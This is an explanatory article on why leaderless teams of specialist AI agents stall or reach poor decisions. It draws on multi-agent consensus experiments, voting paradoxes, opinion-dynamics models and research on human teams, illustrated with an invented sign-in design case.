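# Why teams of specialist AI agents without a leader struggle to reach decisions

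## What counts as a failure to decide in a team of specialist agents?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on the same task, or in the same workspace, and exchange messages. An agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) that works through a task in steps. It reads its instructions and any new messages, takes an action such as running code or writing to a teammate, reads the result and continues. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents more briefly as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

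Specialist agents differ from their teammates in role, private information, objective or underlying model. They form a peer team when no member has authority over the rest. The members of a peer team have to turn several positions into one decision themselves.

Developers often avoid this arrangement, and Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises most of them to start with a lead agent that hands out subtasks. Peer teams are appearing anyway. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 copies of Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. With no agent in charge, each copy chose its own next task and wrote a small text file to claim it, so that no two would take the same one. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, the team produced 100,000 lines of code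 that could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini wanted agents to work on several bugs at once and to specialize, so one merged duplicate code, another worked on the compiler's speed, and another wrote documentation.

Other peer teams form without anyone designing them. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) point out in *Worse Together* that programmers' agents already share code repositories, and several people's agents can add items to one group order on the delivery service DoorDash. Each agent in these teams acts for a different person, so there may be nobody who can appoint a leader.

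### An invented case

Suppose a company asks three agents to choose one of three designs for a new customer sign-in system. The security agent has instructions to keep attackers out, the cost agent to keep spending down, and the usability agent to make signing in easy.

| Design | Protection | Cost | Ease of use |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A | strongest | highest | hardest |
| B | middling | lowest | middling |
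| C | weakest | middling | easiest |

Suppose the security agent initially favours A, the cost agent B and the usability agent C. Suppose also that A is the right choice, because only A will pass the tests the company runs after the decision. The agents cannot see those tests.

### How a team talks, and when it stops

In experiments, teams of agents usually talk in rounds. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), each of four agents first answered alone. They then had four rounds of open discussion, in a random speaking order. Afterward, each agent answered again, and the majority answer became the team's.

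*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) used a different stopping rule. Its agents had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent sent all the others a number and a reason, read the ones it received, and voted to stop or continue. The run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds if that never happened.

The stopping rule limits what an experiment can detect. A team that must vote after its fourth round always produces an answer unless the vote ties, so Pappu and colleagues could measure bad decisions but could observe almost no failures to decide. Berdoz and colleagues could count the teams that never decided, and they found many, even though no agent had a stake in which number the team chose.

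Outside the laboratory, agents may read and write to a shared document or database whenever they have something to add, rather than in rounds. The developer then has to decide when they should stop. Anthropic suggests a time budget, a cut-off after some number of cycles without new findings, or an agent that judges when the answer is good enough. Without such a rule, agents can keep responding to each other's findings, increasing the computing bill without bringing the work any closer to an end.

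### Four ways in which members can differ

The smallest difference between specialist agents is a role prompt, a set of instructions that assigns the model a part, such as security reviewer or devil's advocate. A role prompt adds no knowledge by itself, and three copies of one model with three role prompts still have the same training. Copies can behave much alike when their instructions are also similar. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that began building a game at the same moment chose the same name for their branch of the code.

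Private information is different because it gives one member facts that the others cannot see. Pappu and colleagues borrowed a task from organisational psychology in which a team ranks four candidates for student president. The facts that every agent has point to the wrong ranking. Each agent also has facts about one candidate that no other agent has, and the team can find the best candidate only by combining all of these facts. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile.

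Members can also have different objectives. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. Sharing facts could not make those orders compatible, so at least one copy had to give way. The objectives in *Worse Together* conflict less. In one of its environments, agents working for 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs, but every agent can get part of what its user asked for if the team sets sensible priorities.

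Finally, the agents may run on different models, with different training and strengths. Pappu and colleagues mixed models from Anthropic and OpenAI for their tests on academic question sets. The expert in such a team changes from question to question, and a model that is weaker overall sometimes has the right answer when the stronger ones do not.

A real team may combine all four differences. The company's security agent could have its own role prompt, a folder of audit reports that only it can open, an order to block anything risky, and a model from a different developer. If that team fails, it is hard to tell which difference caused the failure. Experiments vary only some of the four at a time, and a result about private facts may not hold for conflicting orders.

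### Leaders and coordinators

A leader is a member with authority to direct the others or to make the final decision, and an agent can have either power without the other. Paliskara and colleagues tried two kinds of leader in the environment with the shared computing budget. An advisory leader sent the other agents directions, but they kept control of their jobs. A deciding leader held the only tools that could change a job, so teammates that disagreed could argue with it but couldn't change the jobs themselves. In the sign-in case, an advisory leader might recommend A, and the cost and usability agents could still refuse. A deciding leader would pick a design and end the discussion.

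Calling an agent the leader does not show how much power it has. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an experimental feature in which one session leads a team of others for as long as the session lasts. The lead assigns tasks and combines results, while teammates with roles such as security, performance and testing message one another directly. But when a teammate submits a plan for approval, the software approves it at once, without the lead reviewing it, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*.

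Unlike a leader, a single-agent coordinator has no team. It receives every request, holds all the information and does the whole job itself. For the sign-in system, one agent would have all three briefs and nobody to persuade. Researchers use the coordinator as a baseline, and Paliskara and colleagues found that peer teams did worse than a coordinator in all four of their environments. The gap measures how much a group loses by dividing the work among separate agents, but not how much of that loss a leader would recover.

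### Decision rules, liveness and validity

A decision rule turns the members' positions into a group decision, so the same positions can produce a decision under one rule and none under another. If one agent favors design A, another B and the third C, neither unanimity nor a majority vote produces a winner, but a leader's ruling does so immediately. B wins if the agents vote on the designs two at a time, because the cost and usability agents prefer it to A, and the security and cost agents prefer it to C.

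Researchers have taken two further terms from distributed computing, the study of how separate machines can work as one system even when some are slow or faulty. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) presents that field as a framework for designing agent teams, which face the same conflicts, delays and communication overhead. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) connects agent teams to the field through their task, which they generally cannot complete until they reach a common decision.

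Liveness is the property that a group eventually reaches some decision. Experiments can't run forever, so in practice a team fails on liveness when it reaches a set limit without deciding. Berdoz and colleagues set the limit at 50 rounds, so a team that would have agreed in round 51 counted as a failure.

Validity means that the decision meets the stated conditions for an acceptable one. In the number game, all the honest agents (those that weren't saboteurs, which some runs included) had to hold the same number when the game stopped, and an honest agent had to have started with that number. Two-thirds of the votes were enough to stop the game, so six of eight agents could end it while an honest agent still held a different number. The team would then have stopped without a valid agreement.

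A valid decision can still be a poor one. In the game, no number was better than any other, so validity was the only thing to check. The sign-in designs, however, differ in quality. If the company's only stated condition is that the team name one of the three designs, then B is valid even though it will fail the tests.

### Stalls, bad compromises and false consensus

A stall occurs when the team reaches its time or round limit without a decision. Suppose the sign-in agents must agree unanimously within six rounds. In an invented exchange, the security agent opens with "A. Neither of the others stops someone with a stolen password." The cost agent answers, "B. We can't pay for A and everything else this year." The usability agent writes, "C. Customers give up on A halfway through." By round six the messages are longer and more polite. "I understand the budget problem," the security agent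 writes, "but I can't approve B or C." The other two reply similarly, and the run ends without a design for the company.

Agents that readily change their positions can also fail to decide. If they all write at the same time, the security agent may switch from A to C to agree with the usability agent just as the usability agent switches from C to A, so they still disagree.

There is little direct evidence of stalls among specialists. The agents in the number game had different starting numbers, but they ran on the same model and had no reason to defend those numbers. In practice, work can also stop for reasons other than disagreement. Cursor, which makes programming software, reported in January 2026 that it had given coding agents equal status and let them claim tasks in a shared file. Some agents kept their claims for too long or never released them. We can learn little from this coordination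 failure about whether specialists with opposing views can settle on a choice.

A team can also reach a worse decision than its best member would have made alone. Suppose the sign-in agents vote by majority after their discussion. The security agent repeats that only A stops an attacker with a stolen password. The usability agent calls that a fair concern but says A will put customers off, and proposes B as a compromise between A and C. The cost agent agrees to B and adds that it is the cheapest option. B wins by two votes to one but later fails the company's tests, whereas the security agent alone would have chosen A.

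Pappu and colleagues call the usability agent's move "integrative compromise", which means proposing a middle position between an expert's view and the others' views instead of adopting the expert's. In a closely similar case from their transcripts, agents who knew which teammate was the expert were ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. The expert argued against moving a portable heater up the list because spacesuits already control temperature. A teammate acknowledged the argument but proposed eighth place as a compromise.

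Pappu and colleagues measure a team's loss by subtracting its score from the best member's score and dividing the result by the best member's score. The "best member" can mean either the agent with the highest total score or whichever agent does best on each question. Suppose the strongest agent gets 80 of 100 questions right, some teammate gets 10 of the other 20 right, and the team gets 72. The team's loss is 10 per cent against the strongest agent and 20 per cent against the best answers available on each question, which would have scored 90. Pappu and colleagues use the second, stricter standard for their question sets, so a team can beat its strongest member on the whole test and still show a loss.

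False consensus is agreement on a wrong answer, or agreement that leaves out what the members know. Suppose all three sign-in agents read in the same brief that C passed its last security audit, that B is cheaper but less popular, and that most customers find A too difficult. Each agent also has one private fact. The security agent has a report of a serious flaw found in C since the audit. The cost agent has a notice that the supplier is withdrawing B. The usability agent has results from a new trial in which customers used A without trouble. Together, the three facts leave A as the only suitable option.

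In the invented discussion, the usability agent writes, "C looks strong on the brief." The cost agent replies, "Agreed, and it's affordable." The security agent adds, "C passed its audit, so I have no objection." The agents vote unanimously for C in the first round, and none of their messages has mentioned any of the private facts.

The vote for B was also wrong, so a bad compromise and a false consensus can overlap. But one agent already had the right answer before that vote, and the others needed only to accept it. In the vote for C, deferring to any one of the three agents would not have helped, because none of them had the right answer beforehand. The final decision looks much the same in both cases, so researchers can tell them apart only with a record of what each agent knew and how it answered before the discussion began.

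## Can agents agree when they have no reason to differ?

A team of specialists may fail to decide for reasons unrelated to its members' differences. Agents could be bad at agreeing even when they all run on the same model and none has a stake in the result. Experiments on such teams provide a baseline for how often agents fail to agree, and only failures beyond it are evidence that specialization makes agreement harder.

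### The number game

In Berdoz and colleagues' number game, the agents in a team differed only in their random starting numbers. Every round, the instructions told them to look at what most agents were proposing and choose a number that would help the team agree.

The researchers ran 600 games without saboteurs, in teams of 4, 8 or 16 agents. Only 41.6 per cent ended in valid agreement, and the choice of model made the largest difference.

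| Games without saboteurs | Valid agreement |
| :- | :- |
| All games | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Teams of 4 | 46.6% |
| Teams of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that every agent is honest | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned of possible saboteurs | 59.1% |

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B are open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with roughly 8 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Qwen3-14B lost 16 points when its instructions included a warning about saboteurs, although there were none. Berdoz and colleagues describe the alternative instructions as leaving saboteurs out, but the prompt they print also includes an assurance that everyone is honest and the words "trust them!" The experiment therefore compares a warning with a reassurance, and the agents might have done differently with neither. Still, a security specialist's instructions are likely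 to contain warnings, which could slow a team down even if its members have nothing to disagree about.

Most of the failures were stalls, partly because of how the voting worked. Agents were instructed to vote "stop" only if everyone seemed to be proposing the same number, and otherwise to vote "continue". A team split six to two would therefore carry on until round 50 if its members followed these instructions. The same split would have produced a decision under the majority vote that Pappu and colleagues used.

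Berdoz and colleagues do not isolate why 50 rounds were not enough for the agents to converge, but the set-up suggests a cause. In a team of four, the starting numbers are all different almost nine times in ten, so at first there is usually no majority to follow. The agents all move at once, so each has to guess where the others will move. The instructions did not include a simple rule, such as "everyone take the lowest starting number", which would have settled the game as soon as the agents had seen one another's numbers.

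Averaging leads to failure. Suppose four agents start with 8, 15, 30 and 47, and all move to the average, 25. They now agree, but the agreement is invalid because nobody started with 25. The voting prompt asked whether the team had reached consensus "on a valid initial value". Agents that apply this condition will keep voting to continue, and the team may stall. If they overlook it, they will stop the game on an invalid number. Returning to a valid number may also be hard late in a game, because the agents received only a short summary with the previous round's proposals, which might no longer include the others' starting numbers.

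An average would often work well for a budget or a meeting time, but many decisions are choices among fixed options. Agents choosing a sign-in system, for example, can't average designs A and C into a fourth design.

These results come from two small models in one family, with 25 runs for each configuration. If 13 of 25 runs succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be from 34 to 70 per cent. The figures in the table are more precise because they pool several configurations, and the gap between the two models is much too wide to be chance.

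### Easier rules and newer models

Results from a close variant of the game suggest that the original rules caused many of the stalls. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, 15 honest agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model than either of the Qwen models. There was no vote to stop, any shared number counted as agreement, and agents had instructions to move toward the bulk of the proposals. Without saboteurs, 60 to 90 per cent of runs ended in agreement, depending on the settings, with ten runs for each. A filter that removed the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them raised this to 100 per cent. The model and prompt changed along with the rules, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules.

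Nobody appears to have published the original game with one of 2026's strongest models. The closest test is in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), which mixed newer open models such as Qwen3.6-35B and gpt-oss-20b in groups of 9, 12 or 25. In one game, the group had to elect a leader, and it made no difference who won. Every round, each agent voted and wrote to two others of its choice. The group succeeded if one candidate received at least 75 per cent of the votes within 20 rounds. In the other game, the agents repeatedly voted to remove a member, and each removal required two-thirds of the votes.

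Groups succeeded 96 per cent of the time when the agents did not know which models the others were running on. The exception was the removal game with 25 agents, where only 8 of 100 groups agreed on the required minimum of 20 removals within 30 rounds. Agents that can usually agree on one arbitrary decision may still run out of time when a job needs many of them in a row.

When Del Giudice and colleagues showed the agents which model family each one belonged to, the success rate fell to 81 per cent. Agents started siding with others that had the same label, even when the researchers had shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours. A team can therefore split over a difference that is irrelevant to its task. Specialists usually have labels too, such as "security" or "cost", although the experiment did not test role names.

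*Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) tested still newer models. Four agents, running on versions of GPT-5.6 or Claude 5.5, estimated how many workers a business would need in each of three roles. Each agent had a private fact about the coming week, so they did have a reason to differ at first. Gao told them that the group's decision would be the median of their estimates, and never asked them to agree. After ten rounds, their estimates for every role were within one worker of each other in 223 of 240 runs when they read one another's explanations, compared with 21 of 240 when they saw only the numbers.

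The agents in the number game also gave reasons, but no fact made 17 a better choice than 34. An explanation can change a reader's estimate of staffing needs by adding a fact the reader didn't know. It helps much less with an arbitrary choice, where the only useful information is what everyone else is about to choose.

### Larger groups, and agents that act at once

The drop from 46.6 to 33.3 per cent between teams of 4 and teams of 16 raises the question of what happens in larger groups. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) placed agents in networks where each could write only to its neighbours. In the consensus task, all the agents had to give the same answer, 0 or 1, after a fixed number of rounds, which was enough for information to cross the whole network.

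In networks of 4 to 16 agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the consensus task every time, while Llama 4 Scout solved it 67 per cent of the time. The task was easier than the number game, with two options instead of 51 and no vote to stop. The same models had more trouble when neighbours had to choose different groups, a task on which Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 62 per cent. In some failures across the benchmark, agents agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, or followed one without telling their neighbours. Dividing up work requires this kind of coordination, so a team that can agree on one answer may still struggle to share out its tasks.

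For networks of 20 to 100 agents, Grötschla and colleagues tested only Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the weaker models in their study. Its success rate fell steadily as the networks grew and was close to zero on every task at 100 agents.

Stronger models can hold much larger groups together, at least on a very simple choice. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions. They then picked one agent at a time, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked it to choose again. The prompt did not ask for agreement. The probability that an agent chose opinion A closely followed a formula for nearly all the models:

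P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the lead of A over B as a share of the group, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold A, so m is 0.2. With β at 1, the next agent chooses A about 60 per cent of the time, which only matches A's current share. With β at 4, it chooses A 83 per cent of the time, and the majority grows.

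For most models, β falls as the group gets larger, while the β needed for full agreement rises as roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size. The group can be expected to agree in a reasonable time only up to the size at which the two are equal. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000. Even these models, all now old, have limits well above five agents, so size alone is a poor explanation for a stall in a team of four or five current agents that take turns.

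Taking turns matters because identical agents that act at the same moment can block one another. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) used a classic computer science problem in which five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat, so if everyone picks up the left fork first, nobody can. When agents acted simultaneously and without messages, those running on GPT-5.2 got stuck in 25 per cent of runs and those on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90 per cent. Agents that acted at random got stuck in only 13 per cent.

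One round of messages before each move made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but with three rounds it never got stuck in 20 runs. It also never got stuck when even-numbered agents were told to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered agents for the left, so a small difference between agents was enough to end the stalls. Taking turns worked for three of the five models, but Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60 per cent of runs, largely because its agents kept waiting until the time ran out. Sharing forks is different from voting on a design, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck less often with ten agents than with five. But the experiment does show that making agents more alike won't necessarily help them work together.

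### Agreement without a vote

In another set of experiments, large groups of agents nearly always agree, although nobody asks them to. The agents play the naming game, which pairs two of them at random from a population. Each chooses a word from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points otherwise. Each agent remembers its last few encounters, and its instructions do not mention that it belongs to a population.

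*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested this with groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters of the alphabet. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3 settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round, and those on the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended the game to much larger populations choosing between two words. They measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible sequence of recent encounters, then used those probabilities to simulate the agents. Almost all the populations agreed. The exceptions were large Llama populations with two of the eleven word pairs, and a few runs of small Qwen populations with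 a third pair.

The rewards help explain why this works so much better than the number game. A match earned both agents 100 points and a mismatch cost them 50, whatever the rest of the population did, so an agent only had to guess its next partner's word. Each match makes the word more prominent in both agents' memories, so a word with a small early lead tends to spread. In the number game, a team failed even if 15 of its 16 agents held the same number.

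The agents in the naming game also never have to decide together that they are finished. Flint and colleagues decided this for them, counting a population as having agreed once 98 per cent of its recent encounters were matches. For 24 agents, this allowed one mismatch in the last 72 encounters. They let the simulations run for up to 1,000 rounds, or about 2,000 encounters per agent. A team in the number game had far less time, and its members had to recognise the agreement themselves and vote to stop.

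Agents that run on the same model may also favour the same word from the start. When Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, populations always settled on "A", because nearly every agent chose it before its first encounter. The random starting numbers in the number game removed this advantage. Specialists are likely to lack it too if their instructions steer them to different answers.

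A company whose agents need a common file-naming style could probably let them develop one. Choosing a sign-in system is closer to the number game, because the company needs a single decision by a set date.

Even in the naming game, agreement depends on memory and on who meets whom. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026) reports runs of the game with ten agents and five models. None of the 45 runs in which agents had no record of past encounters ended in agreement. When agents had a record, every run reached full agreement at least briefly, but populations on Qwen2.5-14B still agreed at the end in only 6 of 18 runs. A vote to stop can cause a stall, but it could also have let these agents keep an agreement they later lost.

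In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) gave each of 16 agents three fixed neighbours instead of random partners. In networks with tight local clusters, the population often settled into several groups, each with its own letter, because most agents could match their neighbours and so had little reason to change.

When a population does agree, it may not choose what its members would have chosen alone. Flint and colleagues found that some populations settled on the word that individual agents had initially tended to avoid. This was harmless because neither word in the game was wrong. But in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), where groups of small models discussed factual claims, some groups confidently agreed on false ones.

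## How can different expertise keep a team from deciding?

The agents in the number game often failed to agree even though none of them preferred one number to another. Specialists do have preferences, and they may also disagree about the facts or what the task is. Research on voting, opinion change and human teams explains how each of these differences could block a decision. Most of this work predates language models, and researchers have tested only parts of it on agents.

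### Rankings that form a circle

In the original sign-in case, the agents picked B by pairwise votes. The designs lay on a single scale from A, the most protective, to C, the easiest to use, and each agent liked a design less the further it was from that agent's favourite in either direction. With preferences like these, the middle agent's favourite beats every alternative.

One new fact can change this. Suppose a customer trial shows that B is harder to use than A. The usability agent now puts B last, and the other two keep their rankings.

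| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Security | A | B | C |
| Cost | B | C | A |
| Usability | C | A | B |

The security and usability agents prefer design A to design B. The security and cost agents prefer B to C, and the cost and usability agents prefer C to A. Each agent ranks the designs consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which social choice theorists call Condorcet's paradox. Whichever design the team picks, two of the three agents want to replace it with the same alternative. If any majority can reopen the question, the team may move from A to C to B and back to A until time runs out.

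The team can prevent this by dropping each design once it loses a vote. The order of the votes then determines the result.

| First vote | Second vote | Decision |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A beats B | C beats A | C |
| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |

The design that enters last always wins, so an agent that sets the order can get its favourite chosen by putting it last. The order can also decide the result by accident. If a program puts the designs to the vote alphabetically, the team chooses C, which has the weakest protection.

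An agent that looks ahead can avoid its least preferred outcome by voting against its own preference in an early round. Under alphabetical order, the security agent could vote for B over A in the first round. B would then beat C, and the security agent would get its second choice rather than its last. Whoever sets the order has to anticipate such votes.

With a fourth option, the order of votes can lead the team to choose an option when every member prefers the same alternative. Suppose D is the same product as B, but bought through a reseller and slightly worse on all three counts. The security agent ranks the options A, B, D, C; the cost agent ranks them B, D, C, A; and the usability agent ranks them C, A, B, D. If the team first votes between A and B, A wins. C then beats A, and D beats C. The team adopts D, although all three agents prefer B.

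McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved a much broader version for options that vary continuously, such as budgets with several headings. If no two members' preferences coincide locally, a series of pairwise votes can generally lead to almost any option, even one that everyone likes less than another option.

Circles are uncommon when rankings are random. Three agents can rank three designs in 216 combinations, and 12 of these, about 6 per cent, form a circle. But specialists' rankings are not random. If the agents disagree along one scale, such as protection against convenience, their rankings will not form a circle. If each agent has its own criterion and the designs score differently on every one, a circle forms more easily.

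Discussion can also remove a circle. In the sign-in case, the circle disappears as soon as any agent swaps two neighbouring designs in its ranking. For example, if the cost agent decides that A is better value than C, A beats both of the others. So the circle can cause a stall only if all three agents keep their rankings.

### Attachment to a first position

In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model of people who listen to one another but stay attached to their first opinions. In its simplest form, each member updates its position according to this formula:

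x_i(t+1) = λ · m_i(t) + (1 − λ) · x_i(0)

Here x_i(t) is member i's position in round t, and x_i(0) is its starting position. The term m_i(t) is a weighted mean of all members' current positions, including member i's. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how open the member is to influence.

Suppose the sign-in team must set the percentage of sign-ins that require an extra check, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. The usability agent starts at 0, the cost agent at 50 and the security agent at 100. They give all three positions equal weight, and λ is 0.5, so each round puts every agent halfway between its starting position and the current mean. After one round, the usability agent is at 25, the cost agent is still at 50 and the security agent is at 75. The mean is still 50, so every later round gives the same three positions, and the disagreement stays at half its original size.

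With λ at 0.9, the agents would settle at 45, 50 and 55. In general, discussion leaves a fraction 1 − λ of the original gap, so they agree fully only when λ is 1.

A persuasive leader doesn't close the gap. Suppose everyone, including the security agent itself, gives the security agent's position 80 per cent of the weight and the other two positions 10 per cent each. The weighted mean settles at 85, and the agents end at 42.5, 67.5 and 92.5. They have all moved towards the leader's position, but the highest and lowest are still 50 points apart. A leader with authority to decide can choose a number whether or not the others agree. A rule that takes the median would also end the discussion.

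*Intransigence or compromise* (2026) covers the general case, where members can differ in how stubborn they are. If every member can influence every other, at least indirectly, and at least one is stubborn, the positions always settle, each at a weighted average of the starting positions.

If the security agent never moves from 100 and its teammates have no attachment to their own positions, both teammates eventually move to 100. A lasting disagreement requires at least two agents that hold on to their own positions. A company that orders only its security agent never to compromise may therefore get a quick decision in that agent's favour rather than a stall.

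In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated how attached language-model agents are to their first positions. They fitted the model to 20-round discussions in which teams of five agents talked about an invented person called Noah. Each agent started with a different attitude, from strongly positive to strongly negative, and software scored how positive each message was. The average λ ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large. With equal weights, the sign-in agents would finish about 18 points apart if λ were 0.82 and 2 points apart if it were 0.98.

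He and colleagues also ran a team of five different models, which took longer to converge than the teams of identical agents. But they tested only one arrangement of starting attitudes. The estimates of λ in the mixed team were still between 0.86 and 1, so mixing the models did not obviously make the agents more stubborn.

Agents were even less attached to their first opinions in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026), where groups of 30 agents argued about climate change, vaccines or gun control. The experiments used three families of open models. In the fitted equations, an agent's first opinion never had a weight above 0.04, even though the agents were repeatedly reminded of it. Agents drifted much more strongly towards an opinion that depended on the model and the topic, which had a weight between 0.17 and 0.37. Adding this drift to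 the equations reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88 per cent.

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) similarly found that agents usually agreed, and that their final opinions depended much more on the subject and the model's biases than on their starting opinions. Specialists that run on the same model share these biases, which makes them less likely to stall. But this could also produce false consensus, because the agents may be returning to an opinion from their training instead of weighing one another's arguments. Specialists that run on different models could have biases that lead them to disagree, although Probine and colleagues did not test groups that mixed models.

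The Friedkin–Johnsen model also fails when agents become more confident than any of them was at the start. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) asked groups of three agents to diagnose a disease from its symptoms. In some runs, an agent's probability for the right diagnosis rose above every agent's starting value, which cannot happen if agents only average their starting positions. An equation with a hidden built-in belief predicted new runs much better for Llama-3.1-70B, but did worse than simple averaging for gpt-oss-20b. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* tested three assumptions of classical consensus models using eight language models, and all three assumptions failed.

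The formula therefore helps explain why persuasion may not be enough, but it doesn't reliably predict what a given team will do. Developers can make agents stubborn on purpose, though. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a numerical layer that tracks an agent's belief and has a setting for stubbornness. In tests with models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the setting could be inferred from the agents' language. An instruction such as "never approve a design with a known flaw" might have a similar effect, and specialists are more likely than other agents to be given one.

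### Agreement on the reasons but not on the conclusion

A team can also contradict itself even when every member reasons correctly. Suppose the agents are deciding whether to ship design A this month, and they all agree that the company should ship it only if it is both safe and affordable.

| Agent | Safe? | Affordable? | Ship? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Security | Yes | No | No |
| Cost | No | Yes | No |
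| Usability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The team votes two to one that the design is safe, and two to one that it is affordable. It then votes two to one against shipping, although it has just agreed that the design meets both conditions for shipping.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) discusses this "discursive dilemma" and a theorem that List and Pettit had published two years earlier. The theorem concerns procedures that turn members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into judgments for the group. No such procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it must work for any consistent judgments the members might hold, count all members equally and treat every question in the same way. Changing the voting threshold will not solve the problem in general.

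The team would ship if it voted only on the two conditions and deduced the conclusion, but not if it voted only on the conclusion. Either procedure produces a decision, so the dilemma need not stall the team. A stall is more likely if nobody chose a procedure in advance, because the usability agent can then correctly cite the majority votes on safety and cost, while the other two can correctly cite the majority vote against shipping. The team may also get stuck if the company's software rejects any report whose conclusion contradicts its reasons.

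A team of specialists could settle the disagreement in a way that identical agents could not. It could let the security agent judge whether the design is safe and the cost agent judge whether it is affordable, then deduce the decision from their answers. Each specialist approves the design on its own subject and objects only on the other's, so the company would ship. Like a leader's ruling, this arrangement gives up equal votes, and it works only if each specialist is right about its own subject and the others accept its judgment.

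List (2002) showed in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that the dilemma also disappears when the members can be lined up in one order so that, on every question, those who answer yes are all on one side and those who answer no are all on the other. This would hold if the agents differed only in caution, with one rejecting the design on both counts, another accepting only that it was affordable, and the third accepting everything. The majority's judgment on each question would then match that of the agent in the middle. The agents in the table cannot be lined up this way because two of the specialists each doubt a different condition.

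### Different pictures of the problem

A vote makes sense only if the members are answering the same question, and organisational researchers have found that people from different professions often are not. Cronin and Weingart (2007), in *Representational gaps, information processing, and conflict in functionally diverse teams*, use the term "representational gaps" for differences in how teammates understand the task and what success requires. These differences may lead to conflict because the teammates are trying to solve incompatible problems.

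*Bridging representational gaps through identification* (Wudaru and Prencipe, 2026) describes a person's picture of a problem as a mental map of the goals, the possible solutions, the actions that lead to them, and the causal links between these parts. Two people can therefore agree on a goal and still differ about which actions count as solutions or what would make them work.

In the sign-in team, the security agent may think the task is to stop an attacker who has a stolen password, while the usability agent may think it is to stop customers giving up before they reach their accounts. Suppose a test report gives design A a failure rate of 2 per cent. The security agent takes this to mean that 2 per cent of attacks succeed, and calls the result unacceptable. The usability agent takes it to mean that 2 per cent of customers have to try again, and calls it excellent. They could argue and vote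 for many rounds without discovering that they mean different things by "failure".

Weingart (2026), in *Optimizing interdisciplinary care*, describes a physician who wanted to take a frail patient off a ventilator quickly to prevent complications, and a physical therapist who thought the patient's anxiety and limited mobility made this too fast. They did not discuss this disagreement openly. The physician became dismissive, the therapist "forgot" to submit notes on time, and the patient moved to rehabilitation two weeks late. The case illustrates how a team can lose time to an unspoken disagreement, though it does not measure the effect.

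*Beyond Diversity and Homogeneity* (2024) reports two laboratory studies consistent with this account. Representational gaps harmed communication and increased personal conflict between teammates, and that conflict helped explain why teams with larger gaps performed worse. The gaps did harm beyond the effect of teammates simply thinking differently about the task.

Conflict can improve a team's performance and creativity, according to a survey of 21 student teams from design, engineering and business programmes, summarised in strategy+business' *Conflict May Enhance Team Performance*. Cronin and Weingart (2019), in *Conflict across representational gaps*, accept that conflict can help people learn from one another if they manage it well, but argue that a representational gap more often turns an informative debate into a divisive argument.

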